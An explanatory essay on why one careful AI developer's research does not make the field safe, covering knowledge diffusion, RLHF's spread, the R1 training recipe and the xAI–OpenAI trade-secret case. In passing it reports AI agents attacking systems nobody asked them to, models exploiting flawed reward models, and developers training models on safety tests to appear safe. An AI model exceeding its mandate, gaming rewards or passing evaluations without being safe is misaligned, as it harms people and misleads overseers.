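# Why one developer's careful research programme does not make the AI field safe

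## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable model that could put public safety at severe risk, for example by letting a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control.

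Such a company does several kinds of research. Some researchers look for better training methods, designs and data so that the next model can do more. Others test what a finished model can do, including what it could do for a criminal. Others build safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering out misuse, or protecting the weights from thieves. These kinds of research overlap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. The method has a clear safety rationale, but it also makes a raw model much easier to use, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes it as a default ingredient of many training pipelines. A result from safety research can therefore also improve the products of the company that produced it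 and of anyone else who adopts it.

### A safe product and a safe field

Here, a product is safe if the developer's own model does no serious harm when used by the people who have access to it. Developers put a lot of work into this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's method for preventing misuse. The developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities and, if it has them, adds refusal training, monitoring, limits on who gets access and security for the weights, then has a team try to get past these protections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

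A field is safe only if nobody's model does harm on that scale. That is a fact about all the developers together, and no single one of them can establish it in its own laboratory. Shah and colleagues mark the boundary themselves. They call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and leave out of scope what they term structural risks, harms from the interplay of many people, organisations and systems that a change to one system's safety controls would not have prevented. (A rival's dangerous model is not quite a structural risk in this sense. It is an ordinary failure in somebody else's building. The structural part is the competition that makes the failure likelier.)

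Some critics deny that a developer's work on its own model counts as safety. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) classes such measures as security, because of what they measure and where they act. It also objects that the developer picks the risk categories, sets the thresholds and judges its own precautions sufficient, and so decides for society which risks are tolerable. The argument here does not depend on settling that dispute, because even if a careful developer's model is as safe as the developer believes, other developers' models may not be safe.

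### How knowledge leaves a developer

The terms "artifact" and "diffusion" as used here come from Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier with data up to November 2022. An artifact is a product of AI research or development, such as a trained model, a piece of code, a dataset or an algorithmic insight. Diffusion is the spread of artifacts from the actor that has them to other actors, who may either obtain a copy or reproduce the artifact themselves.

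Techniques, results and designs can leave a frontier developer by four routes that involve no break-in:

- **Publication.** The developer releases a paper, code or weights.
- **People changing jobs.** Researchers carry tacit knowledge to a new employer, meaning know-how that no paper records, such as which experiments failed.
- **Distillation.** A rival sends questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers.
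- **Independent replication.** Others rebuild a result without access to the original code or model.

Cottier used a different division, studying four mechanisms called open publication, replication, incremental research and multiple discovery. He defined replication narrowly, as training a model from scratch with an identical architecture and performance within 2% of the original's. Incremental research, where someone makes a small change to a known method and gets something as good or better, belongs with replication in the looser sense used above. Multiple discovery, where two groups reach the same idea separately, is hardly diffusion, but it matters for judging blame because it bears on what others would have found anyway. Cottier set aside leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have played a part by 2022. Anderljung and colleagues, writing a year later, included theft among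 the ways a model can spread.

### The premises and the two conclusions

Call a developer careful if it tests, safeguards and restrains its systems more than its competitors do. The label describes conduct and picks out no particular company. A less careful developer is any that could build comparable systems with weaker testing, safeguards or restraint. The argument then runs:

1. A catastrophe can come from any developer with a sufficiently capable model, whoever that developer is.
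2. What a careful developer learns spreads to other developers.
3. The care does not spread automatically along with it.
4. So one developer's care does not secure the field.

The claim that any capable developer can cause harm is the least controversial of these, though people sometimes inflate the number of developers it covers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey by Seth Baum that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as able as people across most tasks) in 37 countries, several of them run by actors who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes have nowhere near the computing power to build AGI, but the argument requires only a few dangerous developers. The gap between the costs of training and running a model strengthens it. Anderljung and colleagues point out that training an advanced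 model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running one cost vastly less, so many more people can misuse a model than could have made it.

Anderljung and colleagues judged in 2023 that others commonly matched or improved on a newly announced result within one to two years. The speed at which knowledge spreads varies a great deal by route and by kind of result.

The third premise depends on the word "automatically". Dung and Mai note that models today usually get most of their capabilities from the first and largest stage of training, and that the later alignment stage only draws out and refines them. A developer can therefore learn to do the first stage well without doing the later one. Filters and monitoring stay on the original developer's servers, and a decision to hold a model back leaves nothing for others to copy. Dung and Mai also discuss a safety tax, the money or performance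 given up to make a system safe. The higher the tax, the stronger the incentive to skip the safety work. Care can still spread when the tax is low, when it sells (as human feedback did) or when a law requires it, but under the third premise someone has to make that happen.

The conclusion hardly needs the two premises about spreading. If a less careful developer already has a capable model, the field is unsafe even if none of the careful developer's ideas ever spread. The two premises serve to rule out the possibility that the careful developer might stay so far ahead that only its own models are powerful enough to matter.

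The argument can lead to two conclusions. The weak one is that one developer's care is not enough to make the field safe. The strong one, which is a much more serious charge, is that careful work can add to the danger because it equips developers who take less care.

Few people dispute the weak conclusion, that one developer's care does not by itself make the field safe. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) critiques OpenAI's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. It argues that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other actors might still deploy dangerous ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which presents itself as careful, accepts the point too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed three steps for slowing AI development to a safer pace. Anthropic could take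 the first alone, by giving outside evaluators employee-like access, but the second requires coordination across the industry and the third requires coordination between governments.

People disagree about the strong conclusion, that careful work does net harm. Amodei rejects it in a second essay, where he explains that he helped found Anthropic believing that a careful company could make total risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist, partly through what he calls a race to the top, in which competitors come to match its practices. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field," which is the mechanism behind the charge.

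Settling the matter requires knowing what the less careful developers would have learned anyway, and when. Cottier tried to estimate this for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020. He estimated that if the relevant papers had not been published, it would have taken about six months (90% interval: one to eighteen months) for someone else to discover either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it. It is harder to judge whether the danger of having this knowledge six months earlier outweighs whatever good publication did.

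### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how these effects compare. They are illustrative only and estimate nothing about any real company.

Suppose there are five developers. The careful one has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and each of the other four has a 10% chance. Suppose also that the risks are independent, so one developer's failure doesn't change the chance of another's. The chance that all five avoid catastrophe is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65.0%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 35.0%.

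| What happens | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Starting point: one developer at 1%, four at 10% | 35.0% |
| The careful developer becomes perfect (0%) | 34.4% |
| The careful developer stays at 1%, but its results equip a fifth less careful developer at 10% | 41.5% |
| The careful developer stays at 1%, and its example halves the four others' risk to 5% | 19.4% |

Eliminating the careful developer's own risk lowers the total risk by less than one percentage point, to 34.4%. The total would be the same if that developer had never existed, because a developer with no risk and no influence adds nothing to it. In this setting, nearly all of the effect it can have on the field, good or bad, comes from its influence on the other four developers.

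That effect can be large. Equipping a fifth rival adds about six and a half percentage points to the total risk, roughly ten times as much as making the careful developer perfectly safe would remove. Halving the others' risk lowers the total by more than fifteen points. A careful developer might well do both, which would bring the total to 23.4%, well below the starting point of 35.0%. The two effects cancel if the careful developer's work creates the fifth rival but its example lowers the risk from each of the five from 10% to about 8.1%. So with these numbers, the strong conclusion fails once the careful developer's example cuts the others' risk by roughly a fifth. The arithmetic doesn't show whether real examples have that much influence. The weak conclusion holds in every row, because even a 19.4% risk is too high for the field to count as safe.

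### What independence hides

Real developers' risks are surely not independent, and the assumption conceals at least two kinds of connection.

Developers use similar methods, so they may fail for the same reason. Dung and Mai describe a related case, a single system with ten layers of protection, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, and nine of the layers add no protection. After comparing seven alignment techniques, Dung and Mai tentatively concluded that many of the ways to fail are common to several of them.

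Across a field of developers, by contrast, correlation lowers the total risk, because a catastrophe needs only one failure. If the five risks in the example overlapped completely, the total would fall from 35.0% to 10%, the size of the largest single risk. A fifth rival with the same flaw would then add no further risk. The benefit is limited, though, because failures would hit several developers at once, perhaps including the careful one, whose systems might otherwise have helped to contain the damage.

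There is some evidence that different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas chance would produce agreement a third of the time because each question had three wrong options. In a second set, of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

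Exam answers are very different from catastrophes, and measures of this kind are hard to interpret. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that two models that both pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones will agree more than a naive baseline predicts, even without any real dependence between them. Kim and colleagues avoid part of that problem by counting only shared errors, though unrelated models could still choose the same tempting wrong answer. Amodei's September essay offers a more relevant observation. In what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack, and he writes that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

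The other connection between developers is behavioural, because they watch one another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which participants raced an opponent and could choose safe or unsafe development. Their choices depended on what the opponent had done before and on who was ahead, and participants who lagged were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Companies may not behave like people playing a game, but if the pattern carries over, a careful developer that pulls ahead can raise its rivals' risk without teaching them anything. In the worked example, if the risk from each of the four rivals rose from 10% to 12%, the total would rise to 40.6%, almost the same increase as adding another developer.

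### Could careful developers' systems protect everyone else?

The arithmetic also assumes that nothing stops a catastrophe once some developer's model sets it in motion. But if the careful developer's systems could detect and stop the harm that other people's systems do, that developer's care might make the whole field safe. Amodei holds a version of this view. He thinks well-directed AI systems are likely to be "among our best tools" for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

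Evidence from computer security supports the idea. Project Glasswing gave a small group of large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds flaws in software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared those firms with Chinese and Russian ones that had no access. The firms with the model more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds. The number that attackers exploited did not change, so the benefit came from finding many additional flaws before anyone attacked them. Some benefit may have reached outsiders, because independent researchers who hunt flaws for payment reported more of them in other firms' code. But the restricted release also left software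 security uneven between countries, because a developer that withholds a powerful model from attackers also withholds it from many defenders.

Steven Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubted that well-behaved AGIs could defend against the most powerful out-of-control ones. Attack may be easier than defence. People may not trust even a well-behaved AGI with the powers it would need, and the defenders may lack the resources. He thought it unlikely that better cybersecurity or global coordination would solve these problems.

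How well careful developers' systems can protect everyone else depends on the domain. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a general handicap for defenders, who must secure many weak points while an attacker needs only one. In software, defenders can at least use the same model to look for the weak points first. Biology looks worse. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about investing heavily in defensive technology, because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. The assumption that careful developers' systems will not protect everyone is therefore too strong as a blanket statement. The argument needs only the weaker assumption that this protection will leave serious gaps, and on present evidence it will.

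Defence also takes time to prepare. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that controlling which systems get built and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that society should put more effort into adapting to advanced AI. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, makes a similar case for using "adaptation buffers", the periods between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. A careful developer that reaches a capability first can use the buffer to warn others and help them prepare, but the buffer lasts only until a less careful developer catches up.

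## What does a published result give to a less careful developer?

What the leading developers publish partly determines how soon a less careful developer catches up. A research release can contain up to five things, and how much work they save depends on the reader.

| Part | What it saves the reader | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| The news that something works | Money spent on directions that fail | Well-funded developers with strong researchers |
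| The method | The search for a procedure | Competent teams that lacked the idea |
| The code | Engineering work, and settings that the paper leaves out | Smaller teams that would struggle to write it |
| The data | Paying people to produce examples or judgments | Teams with computing power but little money for data |
| The weights | The whole cost of training | Anyone who can run a model but cannot afford to train one |

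Just learning that an approach worked can help a developer a lot, even without any detail. If it has ten research directions to choose from and nine will fail, learning which one succeeded saves it most of the expense. People have often said that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it could be built. A developer also reveals some of this information whenever it launches a product, because the product shows what is possible.

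### The Goldilocks zone

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that publication makes the most difference to people who can apply a result but could not discover it themselves. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

Second-tier developers gain the most from publication, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a top laboratory has a 90% chance of acquiring a certain technique if nobody publishes it and a 95% chance if someone does, a gain of five percentage points. A hobbyist who would never find the technique alone, but has a 5% chance of being able to use the paper, also gains five points. A solid second-tier developer might go from 10% to 80%, a gain of seventy points.

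Which developers gain from a publication depends on the kind of knowledge it contains. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had an idea, even very strong groups gain from reading about it. If a result takes almost no skill to use, as with a ready-made program for breaking into computers, even beginners gain. This is why Shevlane and Dafoe treat the parts of a publication separately. A deep insight helps strong groups that had nearly reached it. Code helps weaker groups, since strong ones can write their own from the paper, and weights help groups that can't afford training. Leaving out the code therefore slows weaker groups, though perhaps not for long, because other people often respond to a paper by producing versions that are easier to use.

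A less careful developer with good engineers and plenty of computing power, but few original ideas, is in the middle of the zone. A rival just behind the leader is near the upper edge and would probably have found most results soon anyway.

Researchers often defend publishing by saying that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher should set this argument aside and ask which choice the whole field ought to make, since everyone can use the same excuse. That seems right as advice to someone deciding whether to publish, but how much harm a past publication did still depends on what others would have found without it.

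### When publication helps defenders more

The same paper can also reach people who want to prevent the harm. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication favours them when they did not already know about the problem, when the news draws more people to work on it, when an effective defence exists, and when that defence can spread easily.

Flaws in ordinary software often meet these conditions. The software's maker can usually write a fix within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and users receive it through automatic updates. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects users less than it seems to. Door locks are different. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

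Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the case of the locks. Criminals have used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone and obtain money. The flaw they exploited is that people recognise one another by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Detection is a limited defence. The team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news so that researchers could study it, found that once a detector had removed the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to catch unless the detector was trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. Their conclusion covers only security and leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories.

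*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) leans towards openness. It cites the computer security community's overwhelming support for open work on tools that can be used for good or harm, because the same tools protect dissidents and journalists, and because people can only reduce harms they have studied. Shevlane and Dafoe would reply that this experience comes from a field where fixes are easy. Both views can be right about different kinds of AI research. AI that finds software flaws is similar to the tools the security community has in mind, and the Project Glasswing results suggest that defenders can do well there.

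Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework for attackers extends to people who use a technology negligently, as a less careful developer might. One important difference is that the danger then comes from a defect in the technology, so researchers can look for a remedy in the technology itself, before or after publication. Publishing that remedy seems like the safest thing a careful developer could do, although the best-known remedy of this kind also turned out to be commercially valuable.

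### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn a numerical reward. Somebody has to define the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table. A simple formula for "clean" will often produce a robot that satisfies the formula without doing what anyone wanted. Christiano and his colleagues linked this problem to worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values, and hoped that a better way to communicate goals would help. They worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Dario Amodei was one of them.

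Their method has three parts, which run side by side.

1. **Comparisons.** A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. This took the contractors three to five seconds on average.
2. **A reward model.** A second neural network learns to predict those choices. It scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). Equal totals give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.
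3. **Optimisation.** Reinforcement learning then changes the program's behaviour to earn higher scores from the reward model, which can judge millions of actions that no person has time to watch.

About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand. People judged less than 1% of what the program did.

Developers can adapt the method to language models by simply replacing the clips with answers to a user's question. Training usually adds a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines the quantity to maximise as the expected reward minus β times a measure of that distance, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people like, and a model trained too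 hard to maximise its scores will learn to exploit its mistakes.

### From a safety method to a product

OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that the team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers and then ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts. The team trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to optimise the language model on another 31,000 prompts.

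The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT model with human feedback took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3 (60 units against 3,640, in the paper's measure). InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should have come only from the text supplied.

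Ouyang and colleagues welcomed the method's low safety tax and were right that it gave the method a better chance of spreading. But the low tax made the method just as attractive to developers who weren't worried about alignment as to those who were. They also acknowledged that a model that follows instructions better is "easier to misuse". Their model, InstructGPT, usually obeyed harmful requests, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The method could also teach a model to refuse, but they left that for later work.

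OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and said it had trained the chatbot with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected data. According to Lambert, Anthropic then used the method for Claude, Meta for Llama 2 and Llama 3, NVIDIA for Nemotron, and the Allen Institute for AI for its open model Tülu 3.

The method spread unevenly, which fits the Goldilocks zone. Anyone could read the papers, but Lambert recalls that open groups could not afford the $100,000 to $1 million that the human data cost, and many companies doubted that they needed the method. In May 2023 other researchers published direct preference optimisation, which uses the comparisons to adjust the language model directly, without a separate reward model. No model that used it had much impact until the autumn, when teams found that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments during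 training). So strong developers could use the method after the first papers, but weaker ones needed the later papers.

### Was publishing it a net gain for safety?

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defended the work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, challenged him in the comments.

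Christiano argued that researchers need to build the basic solution before they can work productively on harder problems, partly because more ambitious proposals for supervising powerful AI use the same ingredients. He expected any capability gained from safety research to be a small share of total progress, since few people do it and they aren't trying to speed things up. He thought companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and that leaving models hard to use would only hide what they could do, making progress slower for a while and then more abrupt.

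Habryka thought RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots, because it let developers control what a model said far more precisely than earlier methods. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he credited RLHF with at least half of that effect. He doubted that others were about to develop RLHF themselves. The only other organisation he knew to have built an RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff came largely from the same group at OpenAI.

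Much of the disagreement is about how much RLHF added to ChatGPT. Christiano believed that training on good example dialogues would have worked almost as well, and that people were mostly reacting to a stronger underlying model with a free and convenient chat window. Two comparisons bear on this, but neither settles much. The natural one is between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, trained on highly rated examples, and text-davinci-003, trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen real but modest differences between them, though other commenters pointed out that the two might also differ in their underlying training data. Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence that RLHF had mattered more. It had behaved so badly in public that he called it commercially unviable, and he believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but that was an outsider's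 guess.

Habryka and Christiano's estimates of the damage were closer than their argument suggests. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, and Christiano agreed that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to that, or 2–5%. Christiano thought the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought it was eight to sixteen. These are rough guesses about the effect of a product launch, and OpenAI could have launched ChatGPT without publishing the method. The papers made it easier for others to respond.

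Habryka worried less about the lost weeks than about ChatGPT drawing more companies into the race. He considered Microsoft and Google less careful than the laboratories then in the lead. This is the stronger form of his case, because another careless developer can add much more risk than a slightly earlier date does. But Google had the researchers to develop RLHF without help, which puts it near the top of the Goldilocks zone. The papers probably mattered more to developers further behind.

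The size of the safety benefit is also in doubt. Dung and Mai note that RLHF suppresses behaviour, such as insults, that companies would want to avoid even if nobody feared a catastrophe, and that it does not scale to AI far more able than the people judging it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they give whoever applies them fine control over a model. It adds that they may still be worth using if they reduce the danger of uncontrolled AI more than they increase the danger of misuse. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) also warns that people can deliberately misuse alignment methods, but opposes halting the research because badly aligned models already do harm.

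The history supports part of the charge against careful developers quite well, since a published safety method, RLHF, gave competitors a much better product. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses RLHF as its example of safety research with "capability externalities", meaning performance gains that come with safety gains. It is much less clear that publication left the world more dangerous, because nobody has shown that developers without RLHF would have stayed behind for long, or that they would have released nothing worse in the meantime.

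### A training recipe that spread in 2025

RLHF also helped developers create a newer kind of training that is openly meant to make models more capable. Where a computer can check an answer, as in mathematics or programming, a developer can reward correct answers directly, without a model of human preferences. Lambert writes that these methods build extensively on the ideas and infrastructure of RLHF.

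In February 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published an important training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in a paper on mathematical reasoning. Earlier systems usually trained a second network, called a critic, to estimate how good an answer was likely to be. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) explains that GRPO drops the critic and compares answers within a group. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns none, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Without a critic, the method needs less memory and computing.

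In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, together with its weights and a report on its training. The report gave the order of the training stages and even described two approaches that had failed, which developers usually don't write down. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning at 147,000 hours of processor time, against 2.8 million to train the underlying model. Anyone who already had a good base model could therefore try the recipe with a small fraction of the total processor time.

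Others did so within weeks. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) lists some of the work that followed. DeepScaleR came out in February 2025, and its developers reported that their model, with only 1.5 billion parameters, had surpassed OpenAI's o1-preview. DAPO, an open-source system for large-scale reinforcement learning, appeared at a major conference that December. Lambert adds that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B mirrored the R1 recipe. Both companies released those models in April 2025, about three months after R1.

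Xiaomi later contributed its own method. Its report on MiMo-V2-Flash was the first to document the modern form of a technique in which a developer trains several specialist models and then uses them as teachers for one final model. By the end of November 2026, Lambert had listed NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V4 among the models that used it, though some of their developers may have arrived at it separately. Its spread shows how little time a reader in the Goldilocks zone needs once the method, the order of the stages and the weights are all public. The companies that used it had varied safety practices, so this is not evidence of knowledge passing from a careful developer to a careless one.

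### Tests for dangerous capabilities

When a careful developer publishes its tests for dangerous capabilities, outsiders can check its claims. But such a test has the same parts as any other research result, and each part can help someone who wants the capability.

The result shows that a model can do something dangerous, which may persuade a government or a criminal group that the effort is worth making. Another developer can train on the test questions and model answers to make its own model better at the task. The method includes elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and extra training to bring out everything a model can do. Elicitation can uncover abilities that even the developer did not know about. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance. Some testers also train a model to be dangerous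 so that they can study it, and its weights would be the most harmful thing to release. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons involve sensitive information that could leak to a rival who takes part in the work.

A less careful developer can also read a competitor's published test results as a sign of what the competitor's next product will do, and hurry its own release. Or it can train its model on the published safety tests until the model passes, which makes the model look safe without making it safe. Testers can guard against this by keeping some questions private.

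*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI systems that carry out cyberattacks. In 57% of them, the authors recognised that their work could help attackers as well as defenders, but only 15% reported any concrete countermeasure. Another 43% released no code, which may have slowed some readers, although the authors did not give security as the reason. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes more precautions. Its authors acknowledged that the methods needed to prove the threat could also help someone build better malware, so they limited the detail they published and briefed several Canadian government bodies.

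Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions suggest that a published warning is most likely to be worth its risk when defenders had not foreseen the danger and can act on the news quickly. That may well be true for a computer worm. But when a test shows that a model can help make a pathogen, defenders may already know about the danger and have no vaccine to offer, while the prompts that produced the result would work for anyone with a similar model.

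## What do researchers take with them when they change employer?

A paper can describe a method correctly and still leave out what readers need to make it work. Direct preference optimisation, for instance, caught on only once teams had found the right learning rate. A researcher who already knew that rate could have told a new employer in one sentence.

### What fits in a head

Tacit knowledge about training large models includes which settings work at which size, how to clean the data, and how to tell early that an expensive training run is going wrong. People could write most of it down but rarely do, and they can only teach some of it by showing it. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories in Britain that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that every laboratory that succeeded had been in touch with someone who had already built one, rather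 than relying on written sources alone.

Knowledge of failed experiments is valuable because developers seldom publish them. Suppose ten research directions look equally promising, only one works, and each takes a month to try. A team that tries them one at a time will need 5.5 months on average to find the right one. If a new colleague can rule out six, the average falls to 2.5 months. A rich developer could try all ten at once, and the colleague would then save it more computing power than time. Researchers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a failure. Someone who gave up on direct preference optimisation too early might have told their next employer that it didn't work.

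Judgement about which research directions will succeed is harder to define. Someone who has watched hundreds of large-scale experiments may develop a sense of which results from small models will hold in large ones. That sense probably stays useful longer than any particular trick, because tricks go out of date or someone publishes them.

People also bring their contacts. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Two of his AlphaFold colleagues followed soon after, as Nolan reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). When several members of a team move, they can rebuild things that none of them fully understood alone.

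### Why the law protects files better

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, which refuses to enforce non-compete agreements, the contracts that forbid an employee to join a rival. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by a partner at the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that California's courts also reject the argument that a former employee in a similar new job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets, because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete. Courts in many other places will hear that argument. California's courts also hold that possessing a trade secret is not in itself misappropriation, so the old employer has to show that the defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used it.

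A researcher can therefore leave one developer and start much the same job at a rival a few days later. Confidentiality agreements still apply, and memorising a trade secret does not remove its legal protection. In principle, even the knowledge that an experiment failed can be a trade secret. But to prove that a rival used that knowledge, the old employer would have to show why the rival did not run an experiment.

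Researchers remember which approach worked, and a court cannot order them to forget it. Copied files are easier to deal with, because downloads leave records and a court can order somebody to hand over a laptop.

Employers elsewhere have more control, and Fortune (2025) listed strict non-competes among the methods AI companies were using to keep their researchers. After a year away from the field, much of the technical detail a researcher knew would be out of date, but their judgement and friendships would be less affected.

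### xAI against OpenAI

A lawsuit between two frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI, shows how the law treats files and know-how. In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok chatbot, and nearly all of them went to OpenAI. xAI alleged that one engineer, Xuechen Li, had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account after OpenAI began recruiting him, and that another, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code to his own device.

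xAI sued Li first and quickly got what it wanted. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required him to surrender his devices and accounts for a forensic search. Judge Rita Lin also barred him from any generative AI role at a competitor, and even from discussing the subject with a competitor's staff, until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files. OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Li has denied wrongdoing. The ban was severe, but it depended on the files, and once they were gone that part of the order would no longer have kept him from working for a rival.

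xAI's case against OpenAI itself, filed in September 2025, went very differently. The secrets xAI claimed ranged from Grok's training process to the cooling of its data centres. They also included methods of safety tuning, so a developer can use trade-secret law to keep safety work from its rivals too. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) replied that "mere access is not misuse" and pointed out that Li had never worked at OpenAI and that, on xAI's own account, Fraiture had deleted the files before he started there.

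At this stage of a case the judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would add up to a violation. Lin decided in February 2026 that they would not. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) goes through what xAI had alleged:

- Two employees who took files had been messaging the same OpenAI recruiter on an encrypted app at around that time.
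- Two others had kept work chats on their own devices.
- One tried, without success, to open an xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI.
- Two had simply changed jobs.

Lin accepted that xAI might have a claim against a couple of these people. But xAI had not alleged that OpenAI encouraged anyone to steal or used anything they took.

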